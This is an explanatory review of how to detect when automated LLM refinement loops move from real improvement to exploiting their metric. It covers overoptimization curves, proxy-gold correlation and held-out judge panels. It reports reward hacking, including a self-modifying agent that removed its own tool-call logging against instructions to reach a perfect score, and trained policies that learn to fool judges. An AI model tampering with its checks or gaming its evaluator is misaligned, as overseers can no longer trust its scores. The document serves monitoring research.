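# Detecting When an Automated Refinement Loop Stops Improving and Starts Exploiting Its Metric

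## How a refinement loop works and when improvement turns into exploitation

A refinement loop is a cycle in which software produces something, scores it, changes it and scores it again, without a person deciding at each step. In current systems, a large language model usually proposes the changes. The loop may work on an essay, a computer program, a model's instructions, or a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Every loop relies on a score that is only a proxy for what its users want. Early on, a better score tends to go with a better product. Later, the score can keep rising while the product stops improving or gets worse, and an unattended loop will keep running and spending money when this happens.

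### The parts of a loop

A loop has five parts. A generator proposes a new version, the candidate. An evaluator scores it. A selection rule decides whether the candidate replaces the incumbent, the version the loop currently keeps. A memory carries earlier versions, scores and comments forward, and a stopping rule ends the run.

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, put these parts into equations for a model that rewrites code to make it more efficient. If c(k) is the candidate's score in round k, the loop records the best score so far, x(k) = max(x(k−1), c(k)). The recorded score can never fall, so the log shows progress or a plateau even if the product is getting worse. Hammar and colleagues ran three commercial models for ten rounds on 50 programming tasks. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while each round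 cost about the same as the one before. They take the score to be the quality of the code, and on that assumption the only reason to stop is that another round will probably cost more than it gains.

The evaluator usually provides comments as well as a score, and much of the improvement comes from the comments. In *RefineBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models refine their answers, most models that revised without being told what was wrong stayed level or declined by at most 2.5%. With explicit feedback on what to fix, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 94.3% by the third turn. Because the loop relies on the evaluator to improve, the evaluator's mistakes also affect the revisions.

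### Four kinds of loop

The simplest loop is a model revising its own text. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one copy of a model write college application essays and another copy judge them, and gave both the same rubric. The judge returned comments and scores from 1 to 10, the writer revised the essay, and the exchange ran for five rounds. The model's weights don't change in such a loop, so information carries over between rounds only through the text of the conversation.

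Evolutionary search works on a population of programs. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, a language model rewrites some of the better-scoring programs, a fixed piece of code runs and scores the new programs, and the high scorers become the parents of the next generation. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in most and improved on it in several. The memory is a database of programs. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) explains that the database ranks programs by measures such as score and diversity and deletes some when it is full.

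Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. The model, here called a policy, answers prompts, a judge model scores the answers against a written rubric, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, this way on instruction following and health questions. Any bad behavior the model learns is stored in its weights, so there is no single edit to reverse, and undoing the behavior means going back to a saved checkpoint.

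Finally, an agent can rewrite its own code. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent picks a feature to add to itself and writes it, and the resulting agent is tested on a coding benchmark. An archive keeps every version that still runs and can still edit code, including low scorers, because a mediocre version may lead to a good one later. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which keeps only one version at a time and replaces it only when a rewrite scores higher on data that the agent being revised never sees.

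### What a rising score can mean

A loop's proxy score is the score it optimizes. The gold score is the best available measure of true quality that the loop does not optimize. In the essay experiment, the judge's marks were the proxy score, and the marks of three human raters per essay were the gold score. The proxy–gold gap is the proxy score minus the gold score, with both on a common scale.

Wang, Hao and colleagues write a judge's score as a sum, J = r + B + ε, where r is the real quality of the answer, B is whatever the judge rewards by mistake, and ε is noise. Optimization can raise J through any of these terms or by interfering with the process that computes it.

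Long unattended runs can produce real improvement. Over eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the incumbent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The final agent also beat its ancestor on four benchmarks that were not used in selection. Srikanth and colleagues then had the agents write fast code for graphics chips and checked whether the measured speedups held up in real training programs. The share of cases that counted as reward hacking fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last. A detector that flagged every long rise in score would have rejected this run.

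Luck in selection also raises the score. Suppose a loop rescores its current version and scores four rewrites, and all five are equally good. On a short, noisy test, one of the rewrites will score highest about four times in five, because there are four of them, and a rule that keeps whatever scores higher will accept it and log a gain. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) found final scores 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy in loops that selected on 16 test items. This is luck rather than exploitation, because the candidate has not come to fit any flaw in the test. Fresh items would erase this advantage, but not one gained from a judge that overvalues long answers. The loop logs a higher score and an accepted change in both cases, and true quality may be falling in either.

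The B in the sum is gain on the metric alone. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes a scorer that measured how much of the relevant code an agent retrieved but not how much irrelevant code came with it, so an agent could earn a perfect score by returning the entire repository. Jarmak withdrew the rule after a day. Georgiev and colleagues saw the same problem in AlphaEvolve, which found loopholes such as checks that tested a condition like positivity only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. How often this happens depends heavily on the task. An earlier study, reprinted as an appendix to *SpecBench* (2026), looked at agents optimizing code. The proxy rose but performance on the real task did not in 73.8% of the optimizations on KernelBench, a set of graphics-chip tasks, and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm contests. These figures include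 lucky measurements, so they are better read as the share of empty gains than of exploits.

Tampering changes the evaluator. Zhang and colleagues had their system try to fix a fault in which the model wrote out fake tool calls instead of making real ones. The agent's code logged special markers whenever it used a tool, so markers in the model's ordinary text meant it had faked a call. One agent removed the logging, against instructions, and reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications without fixing the fault. Another agent reduced the fault without tampering but scored 1.67, so any rule that keeps the top scorer would select the agent that tampered.

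An agent's change to its own evaluation can be a repair rather than tampering. In AIDE², one task's scoring script crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed, and the final agent included a patch that stopped this.

### Reward hacking, defined

Gains on the metric alone and gains from tampering together make up metric exploitation, which the literature mostly calls reward hacking or overoptimization. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the true reward that a policy π earns on average, and J₂(π) the proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

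J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

so that moving from π′ to π raises the proxy and lowers the truth. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms of equal value. If the proxy pays only for the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, which is worse for the owner. If the proxy pays for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, although it still ignores the kitchen.

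Omissions of that sort can stop being harmless when more policies are allowed. Skalse and colleagues prove that once policies may randomize freely among actions, every pair of rewards is hackable unless one of them is constant or the two rank all policies identically. Roughly, this is because average reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state, so each reward increases in a fixed direction in the space of those frequencies. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change in the frequencies raises one reward and lowers the other.

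The theorem guarantees that a bad step exists, but a given loop may not find it, because real agents have limited actions, budgets and knowledge of the evaluator. Jarmak calls the result "a property of the policy space, not a timetable for failure." *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a standard almost no proxy can meet is too restrictive. It instead requires the proxy to correlate with true reward under some reference policy, and defines reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that leaves true reward below what the reference policy earned.

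### Onset, delay and the two kinds of error

Neither definition specifies when exploitation starts. That point is the onset, the round or training step at which further proxy gains stop bringing true gains. An invented run illustrates this.

| Round | Proxy | Gold | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 6.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 1.3 |
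| 5 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 8.6 | 5.9 | 2.7 |

Gold peaks at round 3, which is the onset. Suppose an alarm stops the run as soon as the gap exceeds 0.3. It fires at round 2, when the gap is 0.4, and the user gets a version with a gold score of 6.4, when one more round would have given 6.7. Stopping a run while gold is still rising is a false stop, and this one loses 0.3 points.

Suppose the rule waits for two consecutive declines in gold. Gold falls to 6.6 in round 4 and 6.3 in round 5, so the rule fires at round 5. The detection delay, counted from onset to alarm, is two rounds. If the loop has saved its earlier versions, it can roll back to round 3, wasting two rounds of computing but losing no quality. Without a saved copy, it is left with a version whose gold score is 6.3.

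A missed stop is a run that continues after onset with no alarm. Here the run ends at round 6, and a rule that keeps the version with the best proxy score returns one with a gold score of 5.9, which is 0.8 below the peak. By the criterion of Skalse and colleagues, the proxy and gold scores diverge, because round 6 scores higher than round 3 on the proxy but lower on gold. By the criterion of *Correlated Proxies*, with round 0 as the reference, this is not reward hacking, because 5.9 is still better than the starting score of 5.0. Comparing with the peak is more useful for deciding when to stop.

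The gap also opens well before onset. In round 1 the proxy gains 1.0 and gold gains 0.8. In round 3 the proxy gains 0.6 and gold gains only 0.3, so half of the proxy gain is not matched by gold, yet the round is still worth running. A positive gap alone is therefore not a reason to stop. A threshold of 0.5 would have fired exactly at round 3 and a threshold of 1.0 one round late, but nobody could have known in advance which one suited this run.

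### Why onset is hard to see

Most loops lack the gold scores shown in the table. If those scores were cheap and quick to get, the loop could optimize them directly. Pan and colleagues hired 23 annotators at $25 an hour, and their design called for three ratings of each of 460 rewritten essays, or 1,380 ratings per model, for a loop of only five rounds. To determine whether an improved AIDE² agent was also better at improving agents, Srikanth and colleagues would have had to repeat the self-improvement runs enough times and test each final agent on outside benchmarks, which they judged prohibitively expensive.

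Some gold scores arrive too late to guide the loop. Jarmak built a check on whether merged code changes survive for 30 days. This is a sensible measure of quality, but a loop that proposes a change every few minutes will have made many more long before the result arrives. The measure also covers only the changes that someone approved.

Gold scores are also noisy. Suppose individual ratings in the invented run have a standard deviation of about one point, and three people rate each version. The difference between two rounds then has a standard error of about 0.8, as large as the total fall from round 3 to round 6. Reducing it to 0.05, small enough to detect the first drop of 0.1, would take about 800 ratings per round. Automatic tests help, but Hu and Tang still had a standard error of 1.5 to 2 percentage points when they compared two versions on 600 held-out items. With data like these, noise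 will often trigger a rule that waits for two declines in the gold score.

The onset of exploitation is rarely a single moment. Wang, Hao and colleagues planted a known bias in the judge and tracked the score with and without the bonus it added, yet they still had to define onset by convention. They chose the first step at which both the reward gap and the share of high-scoring answers that used the shortcut passed set thresholds. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and reported the most common result along with the full range. The range was steps 478 to 492 for a bias toward self-praise and steps 301 to 443 for a bias toward a particular format, so the choice of thresholds could shift the onset by as much as 142 steps in the same run. The score without the bonus also came from a language model with biases of its own. Other runs fail abruptly, as in the earlier reinforcement-learning experiments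 cited by Skalse and colleagues, where true reward rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed. A monitor that averages out noise during a slow drift may react too slowly to such a collapse.

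## How the optimized score and true quality come apart

In runs that end in exploitation, the gold score typically rises with the proxy score, peaks, and then falls while the proxy score keeps climbing, as in the invented run in the previous section. Practitioners had often seen this by 2022, but nobody had measured the curve carefully, because that would have required expensive human ratings at many points along a run.

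### The 2022 formulas

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense of human raters by replacing them with a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They treated this 6-billion-parameter model's score, called the gold score, as the true measure of quality. They used the model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels to produce the proxy scores.

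They then optimized against the proxy in two ways. Best-of-n selection draws n answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. To measure the amount of optimization they used KL divergence, which tells how far the distribution of outputs has moved from where it started, in units called nats. For best-of-n it follows directly from the number of samples: KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

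best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast the gain erodes. Both constants must be fitted to each setup.

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the score is βd.

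Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 in a best-of-n loop. The gold score peaks at d = 2.5, a KL of 6.25 nats, with a gain of 1.25 standard deviations. By the sample formula, reaching that peak takes log n ≈ 7.25, or roughly 1,400 samples. Going on to 60,000 samples raises d only to about 3.2 and reduces the gain by less than 0.1 standard deviations, so overshooting does little harm in this case. Reinforcement learning updates the policy at every step and can move it much further from where it started. Gao and colleagues found that it used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit learned from one method can't be applied to the other.

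The formulas also separate two reasons the scores diverge. If the proxy were gold plus independent noise, selecting high proxy scores would partly select high noise. With normally distributed scores, each extra point of proxy would then bring Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)) points of gold, or half a point if the two variances were equal. The gap would widen, but gold would never fall. Gold falls only when there is systematic error, the B in the sum from the previous section. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the β term to errors of this kind, which appear as the outputs move away from the reward model's training data.

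Their gold score was itself a model, so the curves don't show any mistakes that the large reward model shares with the small ones. They also warned that the formulas might break down once systems became capable enough to manipulate their evaluators deliberately. The formulas are best read as a description of GPT-3-era models, although *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the logarithmic one also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's verdicts as the gold score, the logarithmic formula had half the error of a quadratic fit.

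### Recent curves

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) recorded the same rise and fall with current judges. They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on medical prompts, with GPT-4o mini checking each answer against a written rubric. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on a separate set of 1,000 health questions. The training judge graded the answers, and so did Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 points to as much as 44.

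A second run, on science questions, went worse. Gold peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and had dropped to about 46% by step 600.

The gold judge could be wrong too. Yang and colleagues argue that a judge with a constant bias would shift the gold curve up or down but could not make it fall while the proxy rises. This argument doesn't rule out a judge whose errors change as the policy changes. The outputs make it less likely that such errors explain the whole decline, because late in the science run every response reached the length limit and much of the text was repeated headers and placeholder lists. The disagreements were also lopsided. At step 600 of the medical run, 41.5% of all criteria passed the training judge but failed the gold judge, while only 2.5% did the reverse.

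The proposed remedy is to drop a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every step, so that no single shortcut is rewarded every time. Dropping about half hardly changed the peaks, which were 31.5% on the medical questions and 69.8% on science, but it made the later decline smaller. Over steps 400 to 600, the gold score on the medical questions averaged 30.1% with dropout and 28.2% without it. On science, it averaged 57.4% with dropout and 50.4% without it. The science run with dropout still lost 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without it, so a user would still want to stop near step 200. At a dropout rate of 60%, the medical result was slightly worse than with no dropout. Nearly all of these figures come from a single run per setting.

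The fall is steeper in creative writing. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a story-writing model against judges that compare two stories, and rated each checkpoint with a larger judge trained on Reddit votes. When the model was trained against a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before giving its verdict, its rating from the larger judge peaked at 803 Elo points (a scale computed from head-to-head comparisons), then fell to 501 by step 460. An untrained version of the same 4-billion-parameter judge produced a lower peak but a rating of 542 at step 460, so anyone who kept only the last checkpoint would have done better with the untrained judge.

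The early rise in true quality can also be missing. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school math problems and rewarded them when a judge that could not see the reference answer accepted their solutions. None of the 12 pairings of model and judge raised accuracy on unseen problems by more than 4 percentage points, averaged over repeated runs. With a 1-billion-parameter judge, acceptance of the smaller model's answers rose from 62% to nearly 100% while that model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model gained 5.4 points, so the judge had limited that model's improvement. The smaller model showed no detectable gain even with that reward. In a run like this, exploitation starts at or near the first step, so a rule that waits for true quality to peak will not detect it.

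### How much optimization the data supports

If a reward model's errors cause the fall in true quality, training the model on more data should let quality peak after more optimization. Gao and colleagues observed this but found no clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived such a law from a simple selection problem.

Imagine that the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N draws then lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average. Moving a policy by K nats is comparable to picking the best of e^K draws, so the gain from optimization cannot exceed σ√(2K). The data sets another ceiling. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and only some fraction p of those bear on any given prompt, so the data can't point to anything much better than the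 best of 2pM answers. The lower ceiling binds:

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Beyond roughly K = log(pM), further optimization uses information that the data does not contain. This limit rises by only about 0.7 nats each time the data doubles. If every comparison is relevant, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the largest gain the data can support by only about 37%.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as gold and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gold gain, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for the square root of M, and 57.1% for M. The pattern held when they added noise that flipped a third of the labels. But these fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs, and nobody knows p for a real dataset. The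 result supports raising a KL budget that already works by a little under one nat when the data doubles, but it can't be used to set the first budget.

### What sets the pace

A loop's operator would also like to know in advance how soon a judge will fail. One common view is that this depends on how capable the policy is relative to the judge, with a stronger policy making the judge fail sooner. The other possibility is that the judge's own weaknesses matter most. Wang designed the math experiment to test which view is right, and wrote and locked a specification before each stage of runs.

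The measure was the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted, rescaled so that 0 was the starting level and 1 meant it accepted all of them. Two pairings chosen in advance gave the clearest contrast. In one, a judge with 3 billion parameters graded a policy with 0.5 billion, and in the other, a judge with 7 billion graded a policy with 1.5 billion. The smaller judge reached 0.5 on this scale 3.5 times sooner, even though it was larger relative to its policy. On the gap view, it should have taken at least as long to get there as the larger judge.

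How badly a judge was fooled in the end also depended on its skill before training, which Wang measured by AUC, the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Across the 12 pairings, a higher AUC went with a lower final level of fooling (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The interval for the speed of fooling included zero, and 12 pairings were too few to rule out a role for the ability gap. The policies were also tiny by current standards, and only one faced a judge smaller than itself, so the study provides little evidence about a strong policy under a much weaker judge.

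These measurements show when the judge fails, which may not be when quality peaks. In 33 of 42 runs, fooling passed a threshold of 0.3 before the policy's best stretch of accuracy on its training problems. A monitor that stopped at the first sign of a fooled judge would have ended those runs before they reached that stretch.

### Can an early fit forecast the peak?

Under good conditions, a formula fitted to early gold scores can predict later ones. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to 1,000 samples, about 6 nats, and it predicted the scores well out to 60,000 samples, about 10 nats. Those gold scores were averaged over many prompts, though. On a single riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer selected from 10 samples was a sponge. The answer selected from 100 was a rambling description of a tornado, with a proxy score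 nearly four times as high and a much lower gold score. By 30,000 samples, the gold score had recovered, with an answer about potholes. Gao and colleagues also failed to find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, so the loop's own score log can't replace gold measurements.

Small errors in the fit can greatly shift the predicted peak. In the worked example, lowering β by 10%, from 0.2 to 0.18, moves the peak from 1,400 samples to about 6,100. Yet halfway to the original peak, at d = 1.25, the two curves differ by only 0.03 standard deviations of gold score. Telling them apart at that point would take about 4,000 gold scores, even if α were known exactly. The reinforcement-learning formula is more sensitive because β appears in an exponent. With α = 1, lowering β by 10%, from 0.4 to 0.36, moves the peak from 20 nats to 35.

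General forecasting tools do not solve the problem of predicting when the score and true quality will diverge. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave forecasters the first 20% of each of 682 real training runs and asked them to predict the rest. On their skill scale, 0 means no better than repeating the last value and 1 is a perfect forecast. On reinforcement-learning rewards, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting method in the main comparison scored 0.13. No method reliably identified the runs that would later fail. These methods only had to forecast the logged training score, which is easier than forecasting the onset of divergence because the latter also requires the gold curve.

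A fit made on one loop might help with the next, though its general shape carries over more readily than its constants. In the 2022 experiments, policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, and β shrank smoothly as the reward model grew, so interpolating within one family of judges is reasonable. Applying the fit to a different family is riskier. Wang found that judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families ended up accepting 37%, 67% and 85% of the wrong answers they had not accepted at the start. In the comparison of the 3-billion and 7-billion judges, fooling passed 0.3 after the policies had moved 5 to 7 nats in one case and 13 to 16 in the other.

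A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set isn't enough to predict how well optimizing against it will work. Raychev and colleagues found that judges that reasoned first were more accurate at every size, but judges that answered directly produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. Wang's blind test of measures taken before training was inconclusive. The measure selected in advance ranked two of three pairs of new judges correctly. AUC ranked all three correctly, but a random measure would do so one time in six.

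Signals from inside the model may give earlier warning than curves do. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, probed coding models during training for the ability to judge whether work is correct and to predict whether it would pass flawed tests. While visible hacking was still rare, the probe's score predicted when hacking would begin and how severe it would become.

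### Watching the correlation

Since forecasts are weak, an operator has to monitor the run as it goes. The proxy–gold gap has two defects as a quantity to monitor. It grows even in healthy runs, and in the medical run it was already 29 points before the decline. It also depends on the proxy's units and zero point, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. Subtracting the starting gap corrects for the zero point but not for the units or the growth in healthy runs.

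The correlation between proxy and gold, across several outputs for the same prompt, is closer to what the operator needs to know. Consider an idealized optimizer that multiplies the probability of each output by e^(λ × proxy score) and slowly raises λ. Differentiating the averages shows that mean gold changes at a rate equal to the covariance of the two scores among current outputs, and mean proxy at a rate equal to the proxy's variance. Dividing one by the other gives

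gold gained per point of proxy gained = ρ × (spread of gold / spread of proxy),

where ρ is the correlation and spread means standard deviation. So the correlation gives the current slope of the curve, and gold peaks when ρ reaches zero. The gap adds up every shortfall since the start.

In the invented run of the previous section, gold gained 0.80 points per point of proxy in round 1, then 0.75, then 0.50, and then −0.20 in round 4. The drop to 0.50 came while gold was still rising. If the proxy and gold scores had equal spreads, their correlation would show that drop directly. This argument assumes an idealized optimizer, which real training matches only roughly. *Correlated Proxies* supports the underlying pattern with experiments in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar regulation and language-model training. In these experiments, proxies correlated with true reward under ordinary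 behavior, but the correlation broke down after optimization. The experiments don't show whether the breakdown came before or after an alarm based on the gap would have gone off.

The number of gold labels needed depends on the size of the drop to be detected. The counts below come from the standard formula for comparing two correlations (Fisher's transformation) and give an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level.

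| Correlation at first check | Correlation at later check | Gold-scored outputs needed at each check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | about 55 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | about 275 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | about 1,000 |

Two adjustments raise these label counts. First, scores must be compared within each prompt, because easy prompts raise both scores and create a correlation unrelated to choosing better answers. The middle row then needs about 550 labels with two outputs per prompt, or about 320 with eight. Second, noise in the gold score shrinks every correlation. If rating noise is as large as the real differences in quality, the 275 labels become about 660. That number is practical with a model as the gold judge. With human raters, it is close to the 800 ratings per round needed to detect the first small drop in the gold score itself, though the correlation can provide a warning before that drop happens.

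The prompts and the sampling procedure should stay the same from one check to the next, while the current version writes new outputs each time. If the operator rescores the same old outputs with an unchanged judge, the correlation cannot change. Jarmak recommends this kind of fixed reference, with an uncertainty interval around the change and a statistic chosen before anyone sees the new results. Jarmak's own monitor of this kind, which uses the 30-day survival check as its gold score, has never run on live data.

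Correlation can also miss exploitation. If every output uses the same trick, the trick adds the same bonus to each score, which widens the gap but leaves the correlation unchanged. ρ can also fall when nothing has gone wrong, because a converged policy's outputs may all score about the same, leaving little variation to correlate. Both quantities come from the same gold labels, so computing the gap alongside the correlation requires no extra labels.

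## Judging the output with a model the loop does not optimize

The proxy–gold gap and the correlation both require gold scores, but people can't rate hundreds of outputs at every check. The usual substitute is a held-out judge, a second model that grades samples of the output but whose grades never affect what the loop writes or keeps. If the proxy score climbs while the held-out judge's score levels off or falls, the loop has probably passed onset. But if the held-out judge makes the same mistakes as the judge inside the loop, both scores rise together and the check misses the exploitation.

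### The 2024 essay experiment

Pan and colleagues ran an early test of this idea in an essay experiment where copies of one model wrote and judged the essays. They started from 23 essays written by people and ran the loop with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4. They also ran an "offline judge", which was the same model with the same rubric, but it saw one essay at a time, and the writing model never received its scores.

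With GPT-3.5, the judge inside the loop gave the original essays about the same scores as the human raters did, but it scored the revisions much higher than they did. Human scores fell in the last round. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores throughout. Both judges had the same weights, so the inflation came from the conversation that only the judge in the loop could see. One extra call per essay to the same model in a fresh context would have revealed the inflation.

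Pan and colleagues then let the author and judge roles each see either one or three earlier rounds. The scores diverged clearly only when both roles saw the same number of rounds. When one saw three and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant, even though these pairs saw more text in total than the pair that saw one round each. So sharing the context mattered more than its length, although a longer history did widen the gap when both roles saw the same number of rounds. They suggest that two copies of a model reading the same history come to misread the rubric in the same way. With 23 essays in each of the four combinations, the experiment could have missed a real gap in the mismatched pairs.

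The gap was smaller with GPT-4, where the human scores lagged in the middle rounds but were rising by the end. It also varied by criterion. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores and the human scores both kept rising for grammar and punctuation, but the human scores for depth, detail and style stopped rising after one round or fell. A held-out judge's scores are therefore more useful when the operator keeps them separate by criterion.

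### What to show the judge

Later work confirms that context distorts grades in both directions. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten frontier models and found that they often rate an action more favorably when it appears in their own turn of the conversation. The effect is strongest for actions the model has just produced and much weaker or absent for the work of other models or people. A judge that looks fair on a fixed set of other models' outputs may therefore be lenient when it grades its own output in a loop.

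Seeing a low earlier score can also make a judge too harsh. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 fixed texts on a scale from 0 to 5, where 4 counted as acceptable. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, which was actually a random number below 4. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate then fell by 22 percentage points, and GPT-4.1's fell by 14. Two Llama models showed no clear change, and scores for code reviews barely moved. Where the researchers tested remedies, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the old score reduced the shift. In a loop, this bias leads the judge to reject some versions that have become good enough, because earlier versions scored low.

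The simplest protection is to give the held-out judge only the task, the rubric and the current version, with no round number or earlier scores. Comparing versions several rounds apart also helps. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found judges about 200% more inconsistent when the answers were close in quality, as successive revisions usually are.

### Panels from different model families

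A fresh context removes the shared history but not any biases the judge learned in training, so the next step is to grade with models from other companies. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. One judge supplied the reward by grading answers against a rubric. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubric at checkpoints 25 steps apart, and its verdicts were not used in training.

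They measured exploitation by looking only at what the policy had just learned. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge passes it at this checkpoint but did not pass it at the previous one. The exploitation rate is then

weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

If the training judge newly credits 200 criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects 80 of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion that two panel judges reject and one accepts doesn't count as rejected, so the measure tends to understate the problem.

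With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medicine and between 19% and 28% on science, with no upward trend. The level of the rate is therefore a poor sign of exploitation, since it stayed well above zero even with the stronger judge. One likely reason is that few criteria are truly met for the first time within 25 steps, so a judge's random errors account for a large share of the new credits. Before training, GPT-4o mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria. An upward trend is better evidence, but it can't show when quality peaked, because even at a rate of 65% about a third of the new credits are upheld, and the rate ignores criteria that the policy used to meet and no longer does.

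HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, provided an independent check on the medical runs. The HealthBench score of the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still rising at the last checkpoint. The panel had therefore detected a real problem, but using it required three frontier models to grade 300 answers each at every checkpoint, a total of 900 calls. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a stopping signal that takes less compute, the self-internalization gap, which is calculated from the policy's own probabilities.

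Their panel shared only the rubric with the training judge, and removing it reversed the panel's verdict. On the medical run with the strong training judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it graded by the rubric. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had improved by 1.07, while factual correctness had dropped by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including certain content, and very little penalized them for being wrong or bloated.

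An operator who used only rubric-based judges would have let that run continue. A second held-out judge that never sees the rubric costs little to run and can detect the problem they miss. Its preferences are still those of a language model, but they had some support here because the number of incorrect claims in the answers also rose during training.

### Errors that fool every judge

The case for a panel rests on the assumption that an answer tuned to fool one judge will fail with the others. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this on school math, where answers are easy to check. A Qwen3-4B model answered problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained on those it accepted. Zhou compared the final answers with the reference solutions, a check called the hidden anchor because neither judging nor training used it. Over two rounds of training,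 the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20.

The wrong answers had also become more persuasive to other models. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted before and after training in one of the three repeated runs.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the loop's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
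| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 44% | 55% |

After training, the strict three-judge ensemble accepted 55% of the wrong answers in this run and 65% on average across all three runs. It had already accepted 44% before training, so optimization added 11 points in this run and just over 20 on average. The judges' shared mistakes mattered most before training. If the judges had erred independently at their individual rates, all three would have accepted about 24% of the wrong answers before training and 47% after it.

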